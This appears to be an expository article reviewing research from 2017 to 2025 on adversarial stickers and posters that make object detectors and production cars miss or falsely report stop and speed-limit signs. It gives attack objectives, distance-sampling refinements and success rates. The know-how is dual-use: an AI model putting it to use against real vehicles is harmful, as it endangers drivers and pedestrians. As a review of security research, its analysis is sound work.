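An attack's failure can still be informative if the attack has worked elsewhere. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes checking this for defences by running the same attack on a version of the defence modified to have a known weakness. If the attack misses the weakness, its failure against the original is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. Once the stickers were public, the Illinois researchers could have made a similar check by running their localised search against YOLO, with the pattern confined to the same two rectangles. If the search had failed there too, the search itself would have been more likely to be the problem. If it had worked, the failure on Faster R-CNN would have been better evidence that this detector is harder to fool.

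*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) further weakened the argument that localised attacks can't work. It describes a printed patch that made a later version of YOLO miss the objects in a webcam picture without touching them. After December, it was still unknown how often a detector would miss an altered stop sign as a car approached it over a measured distance, because neither group had tested that.

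## 2018 and 2019: tests of altered signs along a whole approach

In April 2018 Chen and colleagues published the measurement that was still missing in December 2017. They drove towards three altered stop signs from about 200 feet (61 m) away, with a real sign beside each one, and counted the frames in which Faster R-CNN detected a stop sign. It detected the real sign in every frame and the altered signs in one frame out of 1,217.

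### Attacking every proposal at once

The team adapted expectation over transformation, Athalye's method of averaging over random views, to a detector. At each step their program pastes the altered sign x′ into background photographs at random sizes, rotations and positions, and runs Faster R-CNN on the resulting scenes. For a chosen wrong label y′, such as "person", it solves

minimise E[(1/m) · Σ L(rᵢ, y′)] + c · ‖x′ − x₀‖²

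The terms r₁ to rₘ are the region proposals that the detector's first stage makes for a scene. L is high when the second stage gives y′ a low probability for proposal rᵢ, and E is the average over the random scenes. The last term keeps the altered sign close to an ordinary sign x₀. A smaller c weakens that term and gives a stronger but more conspicuous pattern.

The sum includes every proposal because several usually cover the same sign, some tightly and some loosely. If ten proposals cover the sign and the pattern changes the label of nine, the tenth can still produce a stop-sign box.

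The proposals also cause a technical problem because Faster R-CNN prunes them with non-maximal suppression, which either keeps a box or deletes it. Tiny changes to a pixel usually leave the surviving boxes as they were, until one box abruptly replaces another, so the search has no useful gradient to follow. The program therefore runs the proposal stage first, then treats the surviving boxes' coordinates as constants while it works out how each pixel affects the labels inside them. At the next step it runs the proposal stage again on the updated sign. This ignores the pattern's effect on the boxes within a single step, but Chen and colleagues found that it worked well enough.

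It also weakens the Illinois group's October argument that loosely fitting boxes would disrupt a pattern, because the detector draws its own boxes in every simulated scene, with their usual errors.

The team changed only the red part of the sign, not the white letters, because people notice colour changes more on light surfaces. They made one pattern aimed at "person", one aimed at "sports ball" and an untargeted one that could produce any wrong label. The choice of label affects how far away an attack works. The team noticed that the detector could recognise a very small kite in the picture but not a very small truck, so a sign meant to pass for a truck would probably fail from far away.

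### Fifteen positions indoors

Chen and colleagues printed a strong and a faint version of each pattern and photographed them from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They ignored any detection with a confidence below 30%. The table shows the number of positions where "stop sign" was not the highest-scoring label.

| Pattern | Strong version | Faint version |
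|---|---|---|
| Person | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Sports ball | 14 of 15 (93%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Untargeted | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The detector labeled the strong person sign "person" in 13 positions. It gave the strong sports-ball sign the intended label in only six, and often labeled it a cake.

The gap between 93% and 13% probably comes mostly from the strength of the pattern, but the team also printed the strong signs on a photo printer and the faint ones on a different printer. The scoring is also slightly generous, because a detector can draw two boxes on one sign. In three of the 15 photographs of the strong person sign, it reported a stop sign somewhere, though in two of them with a lower score than "person". If any report of a stop sign counts as a detection, the detector missed the sign in 12 of the 15 positions.

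Most of these positions have little relevance to driving, because ten of the 15 were within 15 feet (4.6 m), where a forward camera would usually have lost sight of a roadside sign already. The faint sports-ball sign failed at all five positions 10 and 15 feet away but worked at all five from 20 to 40 feet, which matter more for driving. This result comes from only ten photographs, but it is the reverse of the July assumption that attacks weaken with distance.

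All the strong signs failed at 60 degrees. The team said this was because they had not simulated slanted views in the search. The failure could matter at a junction or on a bend, but it hardly matters on a straight road, because a camera with a 60-degree field of view cannot see a sign more than 30 degrees off its axis.

### Driving from 200 feet

In the drive-by tests, the team drove towards each of the strong signs in a parking lot at 5 to 15 mph. They filmed through the windscreen with a phone at 4K resolution and 24 frames a second, then ran the detector on every frame.

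| Sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 (person) | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 (sports ball, once also apple) | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

This test avoids most of the problems of the July drive, which used small prints and two frames a second. The detector found the real sign in every frame, so distance and the camera cannot explain why it missed the altered one.

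The July drive had a better control, because the Illinois group also drove towards clean prints, while Chen and colleagues compared their prints only with a purchased metal sign. Some of their misses at long range could therefore come from the printing. But printing can't explain why the detector reported a person in 190 frames or a ball in 161, and a dull but otherwise normal stop sign seems unlikely to stay undetected until the car reached it.

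The count of 1,217 frames also overstates the evidence, because the frames come from one video per sign and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They show that each sign worked throughout one slow approach, but not how often it would work on another road or in other light.

### Stickers filmed from thirty feet

About three months later, Eykholt and colleagues disclosed the algorithm behind the stickers they had shown in December. They had attacked the second version of YOLO, which divides the frame into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, 1,805 in all. Their search solves

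minimise λ · TV(M · δ) + N + E[max P(s, b)]

P(s, b) is the probability of "stop sign" for box b in cell s, and the maximum is over all cells and boxes. M is the mask that confines the pattern δ to the sign, and N is the penalty for colours a printer can't reproduce. TV is total variation, which the team penalised to extend the pattern's range.

As in the Illinois group's December attack, only the highest-scoring box counts. Suppose two boxes on the sign have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The search lowers the first until it drops below 0.6, and then the second becomes the maximum.

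The search also places and rotates the sign at random in each round, because a moving camera shifts the sign through different grid cells and the pattern has to work in all of them.

The team tested a full-size poster and a pair of stickers. They began filming 30 feet (9 m) from the sign and stopped when it left the picture. The table gives the frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Attack | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
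|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The test was fairly strict for YOLO, because the team counted any box with a score above 0.1 as a detection. For Faster R-CNN they kept the default threshold of 0.8, which makes a miss much more likely, but the detector still found the sign with the stickers in four out of five outdoor frames. The team did not report how often either detector missed a clean sign in the same settings. YOLO probably rarely missed one at such short range, but some of the 47 misses by Faster R-CNN may be ordinary errors caused by its higher threshold.

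Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers covering a small part of a sign can hide it from YOLO in most frames at close range. The stickers worked least well when part of the sign, and so part of the pattern, was out of the picture. Those frames come too late to matter for a car, but so does most of the video, because filming started at 9 m, which is less than the braking distance from 30 mph. The researchers did not test an approach by car and left moving vehicles to later work.

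### Twenty-five metres and sixty degrees

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues varied distance and angle together in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which they presented at a security conference in London in November 2019. Like Eykholt's team, they put stickers on a real stop sign, covering 20 to 25% of it, but they added two things to the search.

The first disturbs the detector's intermediate layers as well as its output. The program runs the detector on two copies of the same scene, one with a clean sign and one with the altered sign. From a few hidden layers it cuts out the part of the feature map that covers the sign and averages each feature over that part, which gives a list of numbers v for the clean sign and v′ for the altered one. The search then solves

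minimise C + p + 0.1 ÷ Σ(v − v′)²

where C is the confidence of the sign's box and p is its stop-sign probability. The last term shrinks as the two lists move apart, so the search favours patterns that change what the network extracts from the sign at an early stage. In head-on views outdoors, this raised the share of frames in which the third version of YOLO missed the sign from 53% to 60%.

The second addition helped more. Zhao and colleagues used street photographs from a search engine as backgrounds. If a photograph already contained a stop sign, the program replaced it with the altered one at the same size and slant. It estimated the slant from the shape of the detector's box. For example, a box half as wide as it is tall implies a view from arccos(0.5), or 60 degrees, to the side. If the photograph showed only a road, the program put the sign next to it. Compared with random backgrounds,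 this raised the miss rate from 31% to 53% for YOLO and from 43% to 67% for Faster R-CNN.

The team then filmed the sign outdoors at four angles while moving towards it from 25 m to 5 m away, in four 5 m stretches. They did the same with a clean sign. In the table, the clean-sign figures are plain averages of the team's results for each stretch and angle.

| View | Clean sign missed by YOLO v3 | Altered sign missed by YOLO v3 |
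|---|---|---|
| Head-on, 5 to 25 m | 2% | 60% |
| 60 degrees to the side, 5 to 25 m | 9% | 83% |
| 10 to 15 m, all angles | under 1% | 70% |
| 20 to 25 m, all angles | 15% | 89% |

Comparison with the clean sign shows that the pattern caused most of the misses, even where the detector was weakest. YOLO missed the clean sign in 28% of frames at 60 degrees and more than 20 m away, but in 9% at that angle when averaged over the whole distance. These stickers worked better at 60 degrees than head-on, so a steep angle doesn't by itself protect a detector. ShapeShifter failed at 60 degrees because it hadn't been prepared for that view.

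The head-on row is the relevant one for a straight road, and it has the weakest results. The team's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 92.4%" over this range of distances and angles, but that figure comes from an indoor video with the camera facing the sign. The equivalent outdoor figure is 53%.

Part of the reason is that a sign's surroundings help the detector considerably, as the Illinois group had suspected in October 2017. Zhao and colleagues filmed altered signs with and without a pole. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 76.6% of frames without the pole and 53% with it, while Faster R-CNN missed it in 81% and 67%. But the attack gained about as much from street photographs, so an attacker can recover much of this loss by including the surroundings in the search.

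The team also drove towards the stickers from 25 m away while a passenger filmed with a phone.

| Speed | Straight road, sign missed | Left turn at a crossroads, sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |

The paper's conclusion gives the success rate at 30 km/h as over 72%, which excludes the crossroads. The paper also lists ShapeShifter's range as 12 m, the longest indoor distance, and so presents 25 m as a record, although Chen's team had started its driving tests 61 m from the sign.

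Another experiment bears on the July argument about scale, although it aimed to make the detector see a stop sign where there was none. The team designed a poster with one pattern nested inside another. From far away, the whole poster looks small and acts as one pattern. From nearby, the centre alone is roughly the size that the detector's small-object branch responds to, so the program searching for an effective pattern changes only the centre in close views. On a cloudy day, the poster produced a false stop sign in over 80% of head-on frames at distances up to 25 m. On a sunny day, the success rate fell rapidly beyond 15 m, which the team attributed to reflections. An attacker can therefore use different parts of a sign for different distances, which partly avoids the need for one pattern that works at every size.

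### Success against other detectors

All three teams built their patterns with full access to one detector. Someone attacking a real car probably won't have full access to its detector, and would have to rely on transfer, in which a pattern built against one detector also fools another.

Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of each strong sign, and counted an attack as failed if the detector reported any stop sign. Six of the seven reported a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign, which Faster R-CNN had never recognised in 367 frames on the road. The person sign fooled the detectors more often, but its results varied widely. Changing the feature-extracting network inside Faster R-CNN was often enough to defeat the attack. With one network, Faster R-CNN found a stop sign in only one photograph, but with three others it found one in 13,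 14 and 15 photographs.

The stickers from Eykholt and colleagues lost most of their effect outdoors when tested on Faster R-CNN instead of YOLO. Zhao and colleagues found the same with stickers built on YOLO, which usually fooled other detectors in fewer than 20% of outdoor frames. But their stickers built on Faster R-CNN fooled four other detectors in 58 to 78% of outdoor frames.

It isn't clear why those stickers transferred when Chen's posters, built on the same type of detector, mostly did not. Chen's team blamed the poor transfer on its iterative search, citing earlier work on classifiers, but Zhao's search was iterative too. Zhao's team credited averaging over many variations, which Chen's team had also done. Some of the difference may come from how the teams counted detections. Zhao's team ignored stop-sign boxes with a score below 0.5, whereas Chen's team counted boxes with scores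 as low as 0.3. Zhao's team also did not report how often the other detectors missed a clean sign. One of them, SSD, could find a clean sign only within 15 m, so the team shortened its videos to about 12.5 m. The figures of 58 to 78% are therefore probably somewhat too high, though not by enough to mean that the stickers failed to transfer.

### The July claim on its own terms

The ShapeShifter drives are the best evidence against the July 2017 claim by Lu and colleagues that a detector would read most frames of an approach correctly, because they measured the same thing. The camera was in a moving car, the approach included the distance at which a driver has to brake, and the detector reliably detected a real sign in the same frames. With one detection in 1,217 frames, a majority vote over five frames would never have reported any of the three altered signs.

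The results of Zhao's team also contradict the claim, though by a smaller margin. YOLO, the family of detectors that the Illinois group had tested in July, missed the sign in 60% of head-on frames. A majority vote across frames might still have worked. If each frame had an independent 40% chance of a correct detection, a vote over five frames would report the sign about 32% of the time. An approach contains many five-frame windows, so the vote would very likely find the sign at some point, though probably late, because these stickers were weakest at close range.

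So the difference between missing 60% of frames and missing nearly all of them is larger than it looks. Only ShapeShifter clearly defeats the vote. None of the three teams tested how much a late or intermittent detection matters to the car.

These tests largely settle the question the July experiments left open, whether one pattern can work in most viewing conditions. They don't show that the July experiments were wrong, since those covered only existing methods. The answer was yes for distance after April 2018 and yes for angle after Zhao's tests, though with a lower success rate and over a shorter distance. Nobody had tested a sign that worked both from 60 m and from 60 degrees.

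Speed was the most obvious gap, since the fastest of these drives was at 30 km/h (19 mph), but it may matter less than it seems. At 30 mph a car moves about 13 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which makes a sign 20 m away appear less than 1% larger, so forward motion alone would hardly blur the pattern. The small drop from 75% to 72% between 6 and 30 km/h also suggests that speed has little effect. Vibration could have a larger effect, and a faster car also records fewer frames. A camera taking 24 frames a second would record about 109 during an approach from 61 m at 30 mph.

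The test range was also too short for higher speeds. Zhao's team tested up to 25 m from the sign and cited a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h. A car at that speed would cover the other 5 m in 0.3 seconds, so whether it could stop would depend on what the detector did more than 25 m from the sign.

The teams accepted that people would be able to see their alterations. Chen and colleagues called their perturbations "overt" and expected people to notice them but still recognize the sign. When they made the patterns fainter, most of the effect disappeared, and Zhao's red stickers, which blended in with the sign, worked in only about 30% of outdoor frames. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes a general conflict between effectiveness, robustness and stealth. An attacker who doesn't need stealth has easier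 methods. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes far less skill and works in any light and from any angle. They added that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

A final limitation was that all three teams used standard detectors trained on COCO. Chen and colleagues doubted that a safety-critical system would use such a model, since the system would not need to detect sports balls. A carmaker's own detector would have different training pictures and labels, and the transfer results suggest that even a small change of model can stop a pattern from working. An attacker with access to that detector could run the same search on it, but in 2019 nobody had publicly done so. Eykholt and colleagues also noted that they had attacked only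 the detector, whose output a car processes further before acting.

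## 2019 to 2026: from missed frames to what the car does

In July 2017 the Illinois group expected a majority vote over recent frames to correct a detector's mistakes. A year later Eykholt and colleagues assumed much the same rule, writing that a real system would generally act on most of its predictions rather than on a few frames. They thought this helped the attacker, because their patterns hid the sign in most frames. Neither group tested a rule for combining frames, and the outcome depends heavily on which rule a car uses.

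### Four rules for eleven frames

Outdoors, YOLO found the sign with the Eykholt stickers in 36.5% of frames. Suppose a program looks at 11 frames, about a third of a second of video at 30 frames a second, and treats each frame as an independent draw. The chance of exactly k detections is

P(k) = C(11, k) · 0.365^k · 0.635^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k frames out of 11. A majority needs at least six detections, and the terms from k = 6 to k = 11 add up to about 18%. A program that accepts a single detection misses the sign only if all 11 frames fail. That has a probability of 0.635^11, or 0.7%, so this program finds the sign about 99% of the time.

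The looser rule produces more false alarms, and a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. A detector that wrongly reports a stop sign in one frame out of every thousand would make 108 false detections an hour at 30 frames a second. The table compares four rules and includes the ShapeShifter "person" sign, which Faster R-CNN found in one frame out of 405.

| Detections needed in 11 frames | Sign with stickers found | "Person" sign found | False alarms |
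|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 3% | 108 an hour |
| 2 | 95% | 0.03% | about 1 an hour |
| 3 | 83% | under 0.001% | about 1 in 200 hours |
| 6 (majority) | 18% | almost never | almost none |

On these assumptions, the stickers defeat a majority vote but not a rule that requires three detections, and that rule still causes few false alarms. So a pattern that hides a sign in most frames doesn't necessarily hide it from the car. But no reasonable rule can recover the ShapeShifter sign, because the detector almost never finds it.

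### Detections come in runs

Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show the sign at almost the same size, from the same angle and in the same light, so a detector that misses it in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, all 11 frames give the same result, and every rule in the table detects the sign with stickers 36.5% of the time. False detections also come in runs. A red advertisement may look like a stop sign for a whole second, which would make false alarms under the stricter rules more common than the table shows.

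The distance at which the detector finds the sign also matters. If a detector misses the sign until a car at 30 mph is 10 m away and then finds it in every frame, any of the four rules will report the sign, but the car needs about 14 m to brake and will still cross the stop line. Voting also adds a short delay. Six frames take 0.2 seconds, and the car travels another 2.7 m in that time.

### What tracking changes

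Driving software usually combines frames by tracking objects rather than by counting votes. The tracker links detections of the same object into a track, which stores the object's position and estimated velocity. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where the object should appear, looks for a detected box that overlaps the prediction, and uses that box to correct its estimate.

The tracker creates a track once the detector has found an object in H frames in a row, and deletes the track after R frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. With those values, a sign detected for 0.2 seconds stays in the car's records for another two seconds, even if the detector never finds it again.

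If frames are independent and the detection rate is 36.5%, the chance of six detections in a row somewhere in 11 frames is about 1%, so starting a track is harder than passing a majority vote. But once a track exists, the same detection rate will practically never produce the 60 misses in a row needed to delete it.

How well a tracker protects the car therefore depends heavily on the order of hits and misses. The Illinois group had assumed that a detector would read a distant sign correctly and make mistakes only later. If so, the tracker is already following the sign when the pattern takes effect and can protect the car well. A pattern that works from far away prevents the track from forming, merely by interrupting the runs of detections that would start it. Several of the patterns tested since December 2017 worked best at long range.

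Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in over 98% of frames to affect the tracker, because it has to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. This requirement applies only to objects the tracker is already following. They also said that no existing attack came close, but this overlooks the ShapeShifter signs, which Faster R-CNN missed almost every time. They acknowledged that real systems usually use smaller values of H and R.

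Their own attack misleads the tracker instead. For a few frames it replaces the object's box with a slightly shifted one, so the tracker infers a false velocity and loses the real object. They tried it on 20 video clips of vehicles, with YOLO v3 as the detector. When they altered three frames in a row, the attack succeeded nearly every time, while hiding the vehicle worked in at most 25% of cases.

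This result shows that tracking isn't secure in itself, but it is weak evidence about stop signs. Jia and colleagues altered video files rather than real objects. Once their attack ends, the tracker needs only six good frames to create a new track, and losing track of a stop sign for 0.2 seconds would rarely make a car run it.

A program can also compare frames to recognise an attack. In *Weighted Average Precision*, Li and Velipasalar (2020) ran YOLO v3 on each frame and on a copy with coarser colour values. They expected the change to affect an adversarial pattern more than a real object. Their program raises an alarm if the two sets of boxes differ strongly in three consecutive frames. Checking three frames instead of one raised its accuracy from 72% to 85% against the strongest of three digital attacks. The gain may be smaller, because elsewhere the paper gives almost 84% for single frames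 with what seems to be the same setting.

The method probably offers less protection against printed signs. It relies on the pattern being fragile, and the patterns the Illinois researchers built for many views in December 2017 survived both filters they tried. An alarm also doesn't find the sign the detector missed, so Li and Velipasalar suggested handing control to a person or falling back on the tracker's predictions.

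### A printed sign and a simulated car

In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether the published attacks would make a car run a stop sign (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*). They printed full-size signs, placed them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m to 4 m away, along the path a car would take. They divided the approach into nine stretches and measured how often a detector found the sign in each, using at least 400 frames per stretch.

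They then used these rates in a driving simulator. For each frame, a program randomly kept or dropped the stop-sign detection according to the rate measured for that distance. The result went to a tracker, then to the route planner from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and finally to the controls that brake and steer the car.

The team tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. They used the Eykholt stickers, Zhao's stickers and a newer attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). On average, the detectors missed the altered signs in about 45% of frames. But at speeds where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

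Wang and colleagues found that the tracker had always begun tracking the sign before the car came within braking distance of it. The table shows why for two of the attacks, and its last column covers a redesigned version of the 2022 attack.

| Distance | Clean sign found by YOLO v2 | Sign with stickers found by YOLO v2 | Clean sign found by YOLO v5 | 2022 attack, found by YOLO v5 | Redesigned attack, found by YOLO v5 |
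|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 100% | 99.7% | 53% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 7% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52% | 4% | 0% |

The simulated car needed about 15 m to brake from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. The 2022 attack delayed detection by YOLO v5, but its effect had almost disappeared by the time the car was 20 m from the sign.

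The YOLO v2 columns show a problem with the usual way of scoring attacks. Averaged over all nine stretches, YOLO v2 missed the sign with stickers 71% of the time, but the stickers had a clear effect only within 10 m. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one, and beyond 20 m it found neither. Eykholt and colleagues had started filming at 9 m, so their test could not have revealed this limit.

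The result of zero violations is limited in scope. Wang and colleagues left out ShapeShifter, which had the best results in earlier road tests. Zhao's stickers also performed far worse than in Zhao's own tests. YOLO v3 detected the stickered signs in at least 90% of frames at every distance up to 20 m, whereas Zhao's team had reported that it missed them in 60% of head-on frames between 5 and 25 m. Zhao's team supplied the image files for the signs, but a different printer, camera or copy of the detector could have weakened the attack.

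Hard braking also helped the car avoid violations. When the team reduced the braking from 6 to 3.4 metres per second squared at 35 mph, the original 2022 attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system. The pattern may not have caused all of these violations, because gentler braking from that speed takes about 36 m, and at that distance YOLO v5 often missed a clean sign as well.

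### Aiming at the right stretch of road

Wang and colleagues traced the weakness of the earlier attacks to two choices in the search for a pattern. One was the mix of sign sizes. An attacker who averages over random views has to decide how often each size occurs, and earlier teams had drawn sizes evenly in pixels. A moving car doesn't see them evenly. Write the earlier formula for a sign's width in pixels as s = fL/D, with focal length f, sign width L and distance D. A car that starts D₀ away and drives at speed v, with a camera that takes η frames a second, has recorded

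F = (D₀ − fL/s) · η/v

frames by the time the sign is s pixels wide. The number of frames per pixel of width is the derivative, ηfL/(v·s²), so it falls with the square of the size.

In the earlier example the sign is 40 pixels wide at 10 m, so it grows from 10 to 80 pixels as the car drives from 40 m to 5 m. If the attacker draws sizes evenly from that range, 57% of the draws show the sign from less than 10 m away and 14% show it from more than 20 m. At a steady speed, the car records only 14% of its frames from less than 10 m and 57% from more than 20 m. Most of the views used in the older searches therefore came too late to affect what the car does.

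The team also limited the search to a middle range of distances. Within the braking distance, the car can't stop in time whatever the detector finds, and at very long range the detector can't find even a clean sign. Limiting the range makes the attacker's task easier, because one pattern no longer has to work at every size the sign can appear.

| Attack and speed | Violations with the original pattern | Violations with the redesigned pattern |
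|---|---|---|
| Stickers on YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| 2022 attack on YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The attack gets stronger with speed because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away. Even the 10% at 25 mph required adding a penalty that made the pattern smoother. The table leaves out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs, as it did with YOLO v2 at 30 mph and above.

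The 80% figure shows how much the tracker's entry rule can help an attacker. Between 20 m and 15 m, YOLO v5 still detected the redesigned sign in 53% of frames. At 30 mph, a camera that takes 20 frames a second records about seven frames over those 5 m. The chance of detecting the sign in at least one of them is over 99%, but the chance of detecting it in four in a row, which two of the team's three tracker settings required, is about 19%. With those settings, the car would miss the sign about 81% of the time, close to the eight runs out of ten in the simulation.

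That calculation assumes that frames are independent, as did the simulator, which dropped detections at random. Real detections come in longer runs. If YOLO v5 missed the sign until 17 m and then detected it in every frame, the tracker would probably start tracking it in time, so the simulation may overstate the redesigned attack's effect here. It may also understate the effect of attacks on a sign that is already being tracked, because random dropping rarely produces the long run of misses needed to delete a track.

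Wang and colleagues also had full access to each detector, and they acknowledged that the effect on a real driving system remained unclear.

### Four production cars

Researchers had already tested altered signs on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving, and claims to be the first demonstration of its kind. The 2022 attack had also worked on one unnamed model. Neither result showed how common the weakness was.

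Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a team that included most of the researchers behind the simulation, then ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had no access to the cars' software, so they reproduced the same three attacks against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN and relied on them to transfer to the cars. This produced six patterns for each type of sign, and the team tested every pattern on each car that could recognise that sign.

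The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 m from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each pattern. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed clean signs in every run.

| Car and sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Keeps a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
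| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and both patterns worked in all three runs. For stop signs alone, two of 12 combinations worked. An attacker who picked a pattern at random would probably fail, but one who could test a few patterns on the right model of car might find one that works every time.

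### A second of detection, a minute of memory

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When the cars drove on, three of the four still treated the sign as present until they had passed the place where it had stood, however long that took. The team calls this spatial memorization. An ordinary tracker, by contrast, drops an object within about three seconds.

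The memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. To hide a sign, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car could store it. A fake sign has to work only once. Wang and colleagues put this into two formulas. They divide the approach, of length d, into n stretches, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate in stretch i. If the car needs a time t to store a sign and drives at speed v, it has d/(vt) chances to do so, and the overall success rates are

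hiding = Π fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t))

faking = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

where Π means the product over all stretches. With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. This is the trade-off between missed signs and false alarms again. A car that keeps every sign it detects comes close to the rule that accepts a single detection.

The team applied the formulas to new outdoor measurements of the three attacks, each tested against the detector it was designed for. The Eykholt stickers hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but the estimated chance of hiding it from the car was 6.6%. The figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for the 2022 attack, and 87.1% and 45.1% for Zhao's stickers. Against six other detectors, including recent ones such as YOLO v8, the attacks hid the sign in about 39% of frames on average, and the estimated chance of hiding it from the car was 12.6%.

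Zhao's hiding attack looked better than the same team's fake stop sign when judged by frames, but the fake sign did better once memory was included, at 87.6% against 45.1%. The fake sign's nested design also matters little, because a simpler pattern already reaches 98.2%.

These estimates probably understate the risk at stop signs, because the hiding formula counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign from 5 m away, when a car at 30 mph could no longer stop in time. Zhao's stickers hid the sign in 99.2% of frames between 15 and 20 m, and in all frames beyond that. If the formula covers only distances over 15 m, the estimate at 30 mph rises from 45% to between 94% and almost 100%, depending on how quickly the car stores a sign.

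The rooftop tests had a related limitation because the car drove at only 5 mph, which the team chose for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to store the sign. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it from a car with memory for the whole 50 m 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% of the time at 30 mph. The low speed may therefore have made some attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

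Memory doesn't explain all the failures either. Car 1 had no memory for signs, yet all six patterns failed on it, and the only car fooled by any pattern had one. The patterns may not have transferred to the cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues called memory one potential major factor but left the causes open because they could not inspect the software.

### Fake signs on the dashboard

A test from November 2025 fits the prediction that faking signs is easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes fake signs tested on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. The researchers drove each car past a sign ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either in front of the car or off to the side. They moved the car away and cleared its memory between runs so one success could not carry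 over to the next. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

That rate is much higher than the 6.67% for hiding, but the two studies used different cars, signs and attacks, so memory may account for only part of the gap. One of the cars in the 2025 test could not recognise stop signs at all, and many drivers don't yet depend on this function. If a car does act on the signs it recognises, a false 5 km/h limit on a fast road could be as dangerous as a missed stop sign.

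The published tests on production cars up to late 2025 therefore give more reason to worry about cars detecting signs that aren't there than about cars missing real ones. The danger from a hidden stop sign is less certain because the researchers judged success by the dashboard display, not by whether the car braked. In the 2023 study, a hidden sign often made the car drive through the stop line, but the car was simulated and the attacker had full access to the detector.
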